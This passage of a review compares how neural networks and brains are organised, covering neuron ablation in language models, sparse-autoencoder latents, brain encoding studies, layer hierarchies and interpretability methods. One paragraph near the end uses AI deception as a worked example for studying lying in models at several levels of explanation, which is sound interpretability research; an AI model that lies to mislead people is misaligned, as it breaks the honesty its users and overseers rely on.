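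When a model wrote freely, the kind of errors it made also depended on which neurons were switched off. One model was asked how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. With its language neurons switched off, it made grammatical errors but still got the physics right. Switching off its physical-reasoning neurons instead led to wrong physics, though the grammar stayed good. This demonstration switched off a much larger set of neurons, the top 5%.

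### How separate the groups are

An overlap of 12.9% is low in absolute terms. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 460 of them on average, so more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are not shared with a typical task in its own domain. Two tasks in different domains share about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a model with two million would share only about two, so the domains are far from completely separate.

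How separate the domains look also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 3%. The specialisation seems to be concentrated in a small number of very influential neurons, with much more sharing among the rest.

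The size of the ablation effect also depends on the method. Giving neurons their activations from the altered question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activations, which removes information without adding a misleading signal. Accuracy within a domain then fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for the other two. Losses across domains were smaller, at about 0.6 points, so the pattern held. But a model can evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons that matter most for a related task.

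Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could make them share neurons even if the reasoning had nothing in common. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks according to how similar their prompts were. They used four measures of similarity, ranging from word counts to a network that compares the meanings of sentences. The resulting clusters scored between 0.04 and 0.39 for how well they matched the four domains, compared with 0.78 for clusters based on neurons. Pairs of tasks from the same domain also tended to share more neurons than pairs from different domains whose prompts were equally similar. This difference was only about a third as large when the researchers measured similarity with the sentence-comparing network instead of the other measures, so similarity of meaning may explain a good part of the grouping.

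These checks compare the questions but not the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and several of the social tasks have emotions. Neurons that help the model produce a number would therefore count as shared formal-reasoning neurons, even if they play no part in the reasoning.

GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but no finer divisions among kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions come from being able to solve the tasks, not from the tasks' wording. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, which leaves attribution patching with little change to trace.

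### One level of modules

The four domains came from neuroscience, and the researchers set the clustering algorithm to return four groups, so the analysis could not have shown that three or seven groups describe the models better. The study also did not compare the models with brain recordings. The researchers assigned tasks to brain networks using what is generally known about those networks, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested directly in people.

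The result is evidence for separate groups at one level, but not for groups within groups. The clustering algorithm builds a tree from any table of overlaps, so the tree itself is not evidence of nesting. Arithmetic problems in symbols and in words use many of the same neurons, which hints at finer structure, but the study reports no test of whether formal reasoning contains distinct modules for arithmetic, logic and code. It also groups neurons by the tasks they affect, without measuring whether those neurons are densely connected to each other, as nested modules would require.

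Evidence from within language suggests that smaller modules, if they exist, are not cleanly separated. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak in ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers switched off attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, until a classifier trained on patients' speech classified a model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich as aphasic. They succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia.

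But the sets of heads for different types overlapped considerably. The search also targeted heads that would produce each type, so finding them does not show that the model divides language along those lines. Researchers disagree about whether damaged models resemble patients, and the paper cites others who concluded that they do not.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops in both brains and language models because separate neurons stop different computations from interfering with each other, and stop learning in one domain from overwriting another. Their experiments do not test this explanation. Another theory is that specialisation saves energy, since the brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's supply and can use less by keeping most of its cells inactive. Training a language model involves no penalty for active neurons, so Han and colleagues argue that saving energy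 is not necessary for specialisation.

### Lobes of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for brain-like structure in the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of in neurons. The autoencoder had about 16,000 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which latents fired in each block. They then measured the association between pairs of latents with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no events. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, their phi is 0 when they fire together in 10 blocks, the number expected by chance, and 0.56 when they fire together in 60.

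The researchers then grouped the latents by these coefficients, without using the latents' directions, and called the groups lobes. When they divided the latents into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. When they divided them into three, the English lobe mostly split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

Latents in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions, so a simple classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its direction better than chance. The relationship was 74 standard deviations beyond chance in one test and 954 in another. This rules out coincidence but does not measure how distinct the lobes are.

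Unlike a lobe of the brain, which is a region of tissue, a lobe of latents is a cluster of directions with no physical location in the network. "Lobe" is justified as shorthand for the finding that latents used in the same kinds of document have similar directions. It does not imply that the latents in a lobe are wired together, that they carry out a shared function or that removing them would disable one ability. Li and colleagues call their analogies "playful" and say they are not meant to be precise.

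A simpler explanation may be that co-occurrence alone makes latents for code and mathematics point in similar directions, as with the word vectors that Nava and Wyart analysed. The researchers chose the number of lobes each time, so the apparent nesting in the move from two lobes to three may come from that choice. They leave open whether the best unit for studying a network is a single latent, a group, or a group of groups.

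### Specialised models and specialised brain regions

A more direct comparison uses recordings of brain activity. Researchers give the same text to a person in a scanner and to a language model. They then fit an encoding model, which predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the language model's activations, and test its predictions on text they did not use for fitting.

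Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, asked whether specialising a language model makes it better at predicting activity in the matching part of the brain. They made six "experts" from each of three models: five for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and one for reasoning. They used two methods, adding an instruction to the prompt and further training. They ranked the six experts by how well each predicted activity inside a brain region compared with outside it.

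If specialisation made no difference, a region's matching expert would rank 3.5 on average. The matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of three models, two methods and three sets of brain scans, and the result was statistically significant in 12. In the clearest case, every region's matching expert ranked first or second.

The effect was usually much smaller. Across all 62 people in the three datasets, the average improvement ranged from about one-sixth to one-half of a rank, depending on the model and the method. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was only about 0.001 higher for the matching expert than for the others.

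The effect is small, but it seems to depend on what the model specialises in. Making a model an expert in zebra stripes or typewriter restoration did not produce the same match with brain regions. Training it on pirate English didn't either, although this changed the model's activations far more. Listing a domain's vocabulary in the prompt usually worked less well than the instruction, but it worked at least as well in two of nine comparisons, so some of the match may come from words associated with the domain.

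Specialisation hardly changed how well the models predicted activity across the whole brain, so an average over all regions can hide a change in which regions a model predicts best. Prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, worked about as well as further training, so the information that distinguishes the experts must already have been in the original models. But the encoding model can use every number in a layer, so the study does not show that this information occupies separate neurons. The ablation experiments of Han and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

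### Successive layers and successive stages

The longest-studied resemblance is between the processing hierarchies of networks and the brain. Researchers fit a separate encoding model for each layer of a network and find which layer best predicts activity in each brain area. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) traces the main findings to 2014 and 2015. Yamins and colleagues found that deeper layers of image networks corresponded to the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Güçlü and van Gerven then found that early layers matched the first visual areas in people and deeper layers matched later ones.

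Newer networks and methods give similar results. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares human brains with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The order of the model's layers corresponded both to the order of visual areas and to the order in which brain responses appeared after people saw an image. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), shallow layers of vision models best matched the early visual cortex, and deeper layers matched areas further forward. Language models matched some of the higher areas but showed no such gradient, so having many layers is not enough to produce one.

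The pattern in hearing is similar but coarser. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with brain scans of 28 people who listened to 165 everyday sounds. In nearly all of the 15 networks that predicted the scans better than a standard model of hearing, middle layers best matched the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and deeper layers best matched the areas around it. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, so it depends on what the networks learned. They found no clear order among the three surrounding areas, so the match supports two stages of cortical processing rather than a longer series.

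In speech networks, the match may extend to earlier stages of processing. According to *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, their layers correlate with activity from the auditory nerve to the cortex. Networks trained on English or Mandarin also predicted responses in native speakers of the same language.

A matching order does not prove that a layer and a brain area do the same job. In a stricter test, *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) translated the brain activity of people looking at photographs into the activations of one layer of an image classifier, then ran the remaining layers to classify the object. Classification worked best when the activity was translated into a late layer, and this was true for every visual area, including V1. If V1 did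 the same job as an early layer, its activity should have worked best in an early layer.

Sexton and Love attribute the conflict to feedback. Most activity in an early area reflects simple features of the image, which the usual method detects. A smaller part may carry information about the object's category sent back from later areas. Recordings from macaques fit this explanation. At first, overall firing in V4, an intermediate area, predicted later firing in the inferior temporal cortex, while information useful for recognising the object flowed from the inferior temporal cortex back to V4.

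*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) reports that the signals V4 sends to the inferior temporal cortex match early layers of an image network at first and late layers shortly afterwards, so a brain area may have no single matching layer.

In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured how well the order of layers in 29 networks matched the order of visual areas in the brain. Networks that recognised images more accurately tended to match less well. Popular rankings can miss this. Brain-Score, for instance, uses only the best-matching layer for each area, so a network can score well even if its layers are in the wrong order.

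### What speech models share with the brain

Even when a layer predicts a brain area's activity well, the prediction might rest on a simple property of the sound, such as its loudness. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the match between speech networks and the brain comes from properties that people already understand. They compared three speech networks, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, with recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast.

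The researchers also built six sets of simple features by hand. These described the sound's frequencies, how those frequencies change, whether anyone is speaking, the speech sounds, the grammar and the meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about every word. They then calculated

shared = (explained by the network) + (explained by the features) − (explained by both together)

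Suppose the network alone explains 10% of the variation in a brain signal, the simple features alone explain 9%, and the two together explain 11%. The shared part is then 8%, so the simple features account for four-fifths of what the network explains.

The simple features accounted for more than 95% of what the real networks explained in their earliest layers, and more than 75% in their last layers. Most of the match therefore comes from known properties of speech, which a network and a brain could both track using different mechanisms. The features are simple in that people can interpret them, but they include grammar and meaning, so the match is not only acoustic.

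HuBERT's layers moved from sound towards meaning. The first layer captured 90% of what the sound's frequencies could explain about the brain signals, but this share fell as low as 61% in later layers. The share for speech sounds rose quickly to about 95% in the middle and later layers, and the shares for grammar and meaning peaked later still. In later layers, information about language thus partly replaces acoustic detail, so decomposing only the last layer would miss some of what earlier layers represent.

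The part of the match that simple features cannot explain grew with depth and was larger in bigger networks. It was greatest in areas of the temporal and frontal lobes associated with more advanced processing of speech. Shimizu and colleagues think it probably reflects complex, high-level properties that their hand-built features leave out, but they have not identified those properties.

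## Where the resemblance to the brain fails

In vision, researchers can compare networks with recordings from individual brain cells. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) reviews the evidence that brains and networks represent things differently. Networks account for only about half of the variance in neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, and that share has barely changed in ten years. Mineault sees no sign that larger and more varied training sets will close the gap.

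### Better classifiers, no better fit

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted these cells better, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) show in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this relationship has reversed. On Brain-Score, the fit is best among networks with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declines as accuracy rises. They found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on other recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies images better than people do, fitted the cells no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

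The more accurate networks seem to rely on different parts of the image than people do. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the areas of ImageNet photographs that help to identify the object, then measured which pixels most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had been trained on images with small changes designed to fool it (adversarial training). It captured about half of the variation in people's markings. The match was much worse for more accurate networks, which made more use of cues such as background textures. Networks trained to rely on the same areas as people also predicted the brain cells better, so the poor fit depends at least partly on training.

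Networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 themselves. They measured how well each one matched activity in the visual cortex and how well its mistakes matched those of primates. With C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations, the fitted curves are

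match with brain activity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where 1 is the best possible score. Raising C from a million to a hundred million lifts the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54, but the brain score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The limit of 1 for behaviour is an extrapolation far beyond the networks they trained. Their brain scores level off instead of falling, which is milder than the decline Linsley and colleagues found, but both results show that extra accuracy no longer buys a better fit.

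This gap concerns content, because the cells respond to something that a weighted sum of the network's activations does not capture. The score doesn't show whether that something involves broad categories, fine distinctions or neither, so a fit of one-half is not evidence for or against hierarchical content.

### Predicting the network from the brain

A standard encoding model predicts brain activity from network activity, so it can miss features that only the network has. Suppose one brain cell responds to property p and another to property q, while a network has one unit for each of four unrelated properties, p, q, r and s. The network predicts both cells perfectly, but the cells predict only the units for p and q.

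In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested how well neural networks predict the responses of cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, and how well those cells predict the networks' units. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the cells' responses often contained units that the cells could not predict. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in either direction. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

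Muzellec and Kar call the unpredictable units "unique" and describe what they represent as inaccessible to biology, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The recordings cover a tiny share of the cells in one region, and a feature could be present in other cells, in another area or in a form that the prediction method misses. The comparison between monkeys is a useful check on the method, but two similar samples of cells would predict each other about equally well in both directions even if both lacked the same features.

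Still, the "common" units were more relevant to behaviour than the unique units and represented features that generalised across species. Mineault suggests that many unique units detect brittle features, which help to classify ordinary photographs but fail when the image changes slightly. In support of this, the brain recordings predicted adversarially trained networks better than standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) similarly reports brain-like sensitivity to small image changes in robustly trained models but not in standard ones.

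If the network's decisions depend partly on features that the brain lacks, a list of the brain's features would not describe the network completely. This is again a difference in content. Nobody has shown whether the features unique to the network are more general or more specific than those it shares with the brain, or whether they form a hierarchy.

### A small shared core

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) seem to have found a much closer match between networks and the brain. They studied hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared also best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly affected its measured similarity to the brain.

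Mineault reconciles the two results by pointing out that the similarity measure mostly registers dimensions along which activations vary a lot. Suppose a network has 1,000 dimensions and the variance of the nth is proportional to 1/n, roughly the pattern that Stringer and colleagues reported in the primary visual cortex of mice. Comparisons of this kind weight each dimension roughly by the square of its variance:

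| Dimensions | Share of the variance | Weight in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| the first 10 | 39% | 94% |
| the other 990 | 61% | 6% |

The network and the brain could differ in all of the last 990 dimensions and still look very similar. Reverse prediction scores each unit separately, so it can detect those differences.

The same weighting can also hide agreement. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that visual cortex spreads information about scenes over dimensions whose ranks span nearly four orders of magnitude, and that different people share these dimensions. "Fewer than ten" is therefore the number of dimensions needed to reproduce one measure of similarity, and brains and networks could share many more. Mineault's inference that networks represent more dimensions than brains is also uncertain, since brains may represent just as many but different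 ones.

### Whether capable networks converge

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. The intuition is that a complete enough sample of the world is compatible with only one arrangement of the things in it. Its proponents speculate that the brain's visual representations are another example of this convergence. Mineault notes that if this were exactly right, neuroscientists could wait for AI models to improve until they matched the brain.

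There is good recent evidence that language models resemble one another. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether an activation from one model could replace an activation in another. They took one model's activation at "France" and inserted it into a second model in place of its own activation at "Germany", in the sentence "The capital of Germany is". If the second model then answered "Paris", the transfer had worked. Before inserting the vector, they converted it with

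z′ = m₂ + sR(z − m₁)

Here z is the first model's activation, m₁ and m₂ are the two models' average activations, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. They calculated m₁, m₂, R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested the conversion on facts about other subjects.

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the converted vector had a median success rate of 41%, about three-quarters of the 55% achieved by inserting the second model's own activation for "France". Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible conversions, including a small trained network, rarely did better than the original conversion.

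A rotation preserves distances and angles. If one model represents "animal" at a right angle to whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals, the converted vectors keep that right angle. But a rotation does not preserve individual neurons, so two models can share an arrangement of concepts without sharing any interpretable units. The result supports the claim that models converge on content, possibly including hierarchical content, but not that they converge on the same units.

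It also compares language models only with each other, whereas Chen and Bonner compared vision networks with brain scans. A session at CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, discussed a stronger hypothesis, that people share whatever networks have in common and lack whatever is unique to one network. If so, comparing different models with the brain would be futile.

However, networks could share features that people don't have. If many networks learn from similar internet photographs, they may all learn to associate a certain background texture with a certain object. The claim that networks converge on the brain therefore needs separate evidence, and brain scores have stopped improving, which counts against it.

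Bing Wen Brunton and Mineault debate these questions in *The Journal of Neuroscience* (11 November 2026). According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A good deal of money is at stake, as Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, among others, have released or begun building large models of brain activity this year.

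Mineault argues that we should expect convergence by default, and that the remaining differences are interesting to study because they could reveal constraints specific to brains. Vision illustrates the case for including the body. A classifier receives a finished photograph, while an animal chooses where to look and then acts on what it sees. If the brain's representations depend on that loop, training on more photographs may not reproduce them.

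Models that make equally good predictions can also differ in ways that matter for an explanation. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well but performed differently when researchers used them to design images that would precisely control how strongly a monkey's brain cells fired.

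### Position inside a layer

The structural differences between brains and networks are easier to establish. In much of the visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and cells that respond strongly to faces cluster in patches. In a standard MLP layer, a neuron's position has no meaning. Take a layer that computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

y = W₂h

Swapping two neurons means swapping two rows of W₁, the same two entries of b and the matching two columns of W₂. If the neurons' activations are 3, 0 and 5 and their output weights are 2, 4 and 1, the output is 3×2 + 0×4 + 5×1 = 11. Swapping the first and third neurons gives 5×1 + 0×4 + 3×2, which is also 11. The number of equivalent orderings of a layer of 2,000 neurons has more than 5,700 digits.

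Standard training doesn't favour any of these orderings either. Two neurons swapped before training receive the same updates in their new positions. Convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors at every point of an image, are a partial exception. Each detector's outputs form a map of the image, but the order of the detectors is still arbitrary.

This difference doesn't affect hierarchical content, because reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network represents. It doesn't rule out a hierarchical mechanism either, because a group of densely connected neurons stays densely connected wherever its members appear in the list, as do any smaller groups inside it. A network's modules could therefore still be found by their connections or function, though not by their position.

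### What wiring costs produce

Position matters in a brain because longer nerve fibres take up more space and material, use more energy and usually deliver their signals later. Researchers can give an artificial network a similar cost by assigning each neuron a place and adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = task error + λ × (sum of |w|d over all connections)

where w is the weight of a connection and d is its length. Put four neurons in a row, one unit apart, with a connection of weight 1 between A and B and another between C and D. In the order A, B, C, D, the sum is 2. In the order A, C, B, D, both connections are two units long and the sum is 4, although the network's output is the same. Training now has a reason to keep connected neurons close together.

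In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained small networks with a related penalty that also accounted for how easily signals could travel between neurons by indirect routes. The networks developed modules, and neurons with similar functions ended up near each other. But individual neurons developed mixed selectivity, responding to combinations of task variables, so the brain-like wiring penalty made the networks more modular without giving each neuron a single clear meaning.

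Topographic models impose a spatial layout on the network directly. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) placed the units of each layer on a simulated sheet of cortex and penalised the network when nearby units responded differently. An early layer developed a smooth map of line orientations, like the one in the primary visual cortex, and a later layer developed patches of units that respond to categories such as faces. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to a language model, which also develops clusters of units with related functions.

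Clustering alone is weak evidence in these models, because the penalty promotes it. The informative results are which clusters appear and how closely they match the brain's. Linsley and colleagues find it hard to imagine topography emerging in a network unless designers induce it. The reordering argument explains why ordinary training does nothing to promote it.

Wiring costs affect the mechanism, but these experiments mainly show modules at one level and don't establish that those modules contain smaller ones. Specialisation doesn't require such costs, since Han and colleagues found it in language models trained without an energy penalty. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether content is organised hierarchically. A patch for faces beside a patch for bodies shows that the network treats the two similarly, but not that it represents one as a subcategory of the other.

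### Loops and single passes

Most connected areas of the visual cortex send signals in both directions, so a later area can alter the activity of an earlier one while a person is still looking at the same image. In a standard transformer, later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a single forward pass. Layer 5 receives nothing that layer 20 has computed, even for an earlier token, because its attention reads only what lower layers have added to the earlier tokens' residual streams.

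A late layer's result can influence early layers through the text the model writes, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so one token conveys at most 18 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream could hold. A model that writes out long reasoning uses this route many times.

Information also moves forward differently in transformers and the brain. Any layer of a transformer can read what every earlier layer has written to the residual stream, while a cortical area receives signals only from the areas connected to it.

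A network without loops can imitate a loop that runs for a fixed number of steps. Ten rounds through one layer give the same result as one pass through ten layers with identical weights, if each layer also receives the original input. The lack of feedback therefore limits how a network reaches a result more than what it can represent. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, recurrent networks, which contain loops, matched the brain relatively well when training data were scarce, but this advantage faded as the data increased.

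Feedback can still change how a network behaves. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to combine images and sounds. Signals from higher areas adjusted how strongly lower areas responded to their input, and otherwise identical networks behaved differently depending on how this feedback was arranged. A network with connections based on the human brain developed a flexible bias towards vision, similar to the bias people show. The benefits for learning and robustness were modest, and the journal judged that the study only partly supported a general framework for predicting behaviour.

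Brain cells also change what they respond to during a single look, while a standard image network gives each unit one activation per image. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes cells in macaques that respond to any object at first, then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. The same cells therefore take part in a broad distinction and then a narrower one. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, found that when objects moved, early responses in the inferior temporal cortex mostly reflected what an object looked like, while later ones represented its motion regardless of appearance. Networks trained to predict how a scene will develop matched the cells best, but no network reproduced this change.

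The match between networks and the brain may also depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found a worse match when the monkeys had to distinguish objects than when they just looked at them. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the networks were built to recognise objects.

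Feedback and changes over time are differences in mechanism, and they don't determine whether the content is hierarchical. A system could learn that dogs are mammals with or without feedback loops.

Standard networks do send signals backwards during training, when backpropagation works out corrections from the last layer to the first. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for signs of backpropagation in brain activity, but the order and location of the signals didn't fit what a biologically plausible version would produce. They conclude that brains and deep networks may represent similar things but probably learn them by different mechanisms.

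## Whether a decomposition should mirror the brain

The argument for copying the brain has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge in a trained network is hierarchical.
2. A decomposition should respect the organisation of the thing it describes.
3. The brain is hierarchical in the same sense.
4. So the brain is a good model for how to decompose a network.

The first premise is true of some knowledge. The final vectors of language models separate broad categories from narrow ones, as word vectors do. But weekdays form a cycle rather than a hierarchy, and standard image classifiers capture broad categories poorly without further training such as AligNet. These findings concern the content of what networks learn. The evidence for nested machinery is much weaker, since Han and colleagues tested for only one level of specialised groups.

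*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the neuron or direction inside the network, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. Contents can be nested without their vehicles being nested, just as dogs are animals even though the word "dog" is not part of the word "animal". "Feature" can mean either the vehicle or the content, which makes it easy to infer nested machinery from nested content.

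The third premise is weaker, because the best-supported hierarchy in the brain is a rough order of processing, while people usually want a dictionary to be organised as a taxonomy. The nearest thing the brain has to a taxonomy is the way the temporal lobe responds similarly to certain groups of things. A dictionary that copied those groups would put human faces on the same branch as monkey faces, and human hands on a different one.

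Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that a decomposition should mirror the brain. A river system and a company are both hierarchical, but you can't learn the company's structure from a map of the river. The brain would be a good template for the decomposition only if its hierarchy matched the network's in detail.

The second premise is the most plausible of the three, and it counts against the conclusion. A decomposition of a network describes the network, so where the network and the brain differ, it should match the network. For example, Muzellec and Kar found units in image classifiers that recordings from the macaque brain could not predict. If a classifier relies on such units, a decomposition based on the brain might omit them.

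Where a network is organised like the brain, a decomposition that mirrors the network also mirrors the brain. Knowledge of the brain adds information only when researchers have reason to expect a match but have not yet checked the network for it. For example, if several language models used separate neurons for social reasoning, as the brain does, researchers would have good reason to look for such neurons in the next model.

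### Hypotheses and methods from neuroscience

This more modest role is still valuable. There are about 2 × 10²⁶ ways to sort the 46 tasks of Han and colleagues into four groups. One of these groupings came from neuroscience, and tests on the network's neurons largely confirmed it. Using neuroscience this way doesn't require a general theory that networks resemble brains, because a bad suggestion will fail the test.

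Neuroscience can also supply methods. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability should borrow a framework from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register, and they apply equally well to the way Llama-3.1-8B adds months:

| Level | Question | Cash register | "Six months after August" |
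|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | What does the system work out? | a sum | which month it is |
| Algorithm and representation | What steps does it take, and in what code? | adds decimal digits from the right and carries | treats August as 8, adds 6, converts 14 to February |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | gears or a silicon chip | particular neurons and attention heads |

These are levels of description, so Marr's framework gives no support to a dictionary with dogs under mammals, although both have "levels".

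He and colleagues illustrate the framework with deception. At the level of computation, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what purpose a lie serves in its behaviour. At the next level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to mislead, and how it combines the two. They would turn to implementation last, asking whether this happens in particular layers or attention heads or is spread throughout the network. He and colleagues think most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected computation. A better dictionary would not fill that gap, because a list of the model's parts cannot settle what should count as a lie.

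They also warn that a complete list of a network's parts, with every link between them, might not be enough to explain how the network behaves. Researchers have mapped the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

Methods from neuroscience can transfer to neural networks even where its findings don't. Ablation resembles the study of brain damage, and it works whether or not the network is organised like a brain. It works better than studying brain damage because a researcher can restore the network afterwards and run the same input again.

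### Swimming pools and billiards

Another reason to want a hierarchy is that people find hierarchies easy to use, however brains or networks are organised. Grandien and colleagues point out that growing collections of concepts become hard to navigate without some structure, and that people naturally organise concepts into hierarchies. If a million latents sit in a tree with a hundred branches at each point, you can reach any one of them by reading three lists of a hundred headings.

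That is a good reason to build an index, but an index made for readers can misrepresent the network. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, the image network that learned from captions. One SAE had a general latent for "pool", with latents below it for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards latent had two children. Swimming pools and fishing ponds both contain water, but the researchers conclude that billiards is there because CLIP learned from language and English uses the same word for the game.

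A simple calculation shows how this could happen. CLIP's training moves the vector for each image towards the vector for its caption. Suppose that images of swimming pools would otherwise have the vector **w** and images of billiard tables the vector **t**, and that captions for both have the vector **p** because they contain the word "pool". Let all three have length one and be perpendicular to each other. If training turns each image vector halfway towards **p**, the two become

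(**w** + **p**)/√2 and (**t** + **p**)/√2

Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to ½, although the images look as different as before. An SAE could now reasonably have a latent for **p** that fires on both.

Moving billiards to "games" and swimming pools to "water" to match human categories would make the diagram look more sensible but describe CLIP less accurately. Someone who then suppressed the "pool" latent to hide billiard halls from an image search might also lose swimming pools, and the revised diagram would not show that the two share a latent.

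The same SAE put angels under birds, probably because both have wings and feathers. A person would call this a mistake, but it may accurately describe which concepts CLIP represents as similar.

Odd groupings aren't always informative, though. Grandien and colleagues also found parents whose children just happened to fire with them, and latents with no consistent meaning. One could test the explanation for "pool" by looking for the same grouping in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. If it appeared there too, the shared word could not be the reason.

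A tool can provide both a convenient index and an accurate one. It could list billiards under "games" for browsing and separately record that CLIP links billiards to swimming pools. It would be a mistake to present the browsing categories as findings about the network.

### Whether there is one correct decomposition

All of this assumes that the network has an organisation that a decomposition can get right or wrong. Williams and colleagues question whether it has only one. They argue that interpretability researchers assume too much when they write of finding a network's "true" features or of "carving neural networks at their joints".

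Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. A brain cell's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by how channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Each level has its own mechanism, nested in the one above. Which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to do, a view called explanatory pluralism. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

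A pluralist can treat feature splitting as a difference in level of detail. If a small dictionary has one latent for base64 text and a larger one has three, the pluralist can use whichever dictionary suits the task, while a researcher looking for the true features has to ask which is right.

Feature absorption is harder to justify, because a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not fire on "short" leads to a false prediction about that word, whatever scale the reader prefers. So pluralism doesn't make every decomposition acceptable, and some will predict the effect of an intervention better than others.

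In one example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word. Several similar features became active, two of which fired on text about green and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one of these two changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

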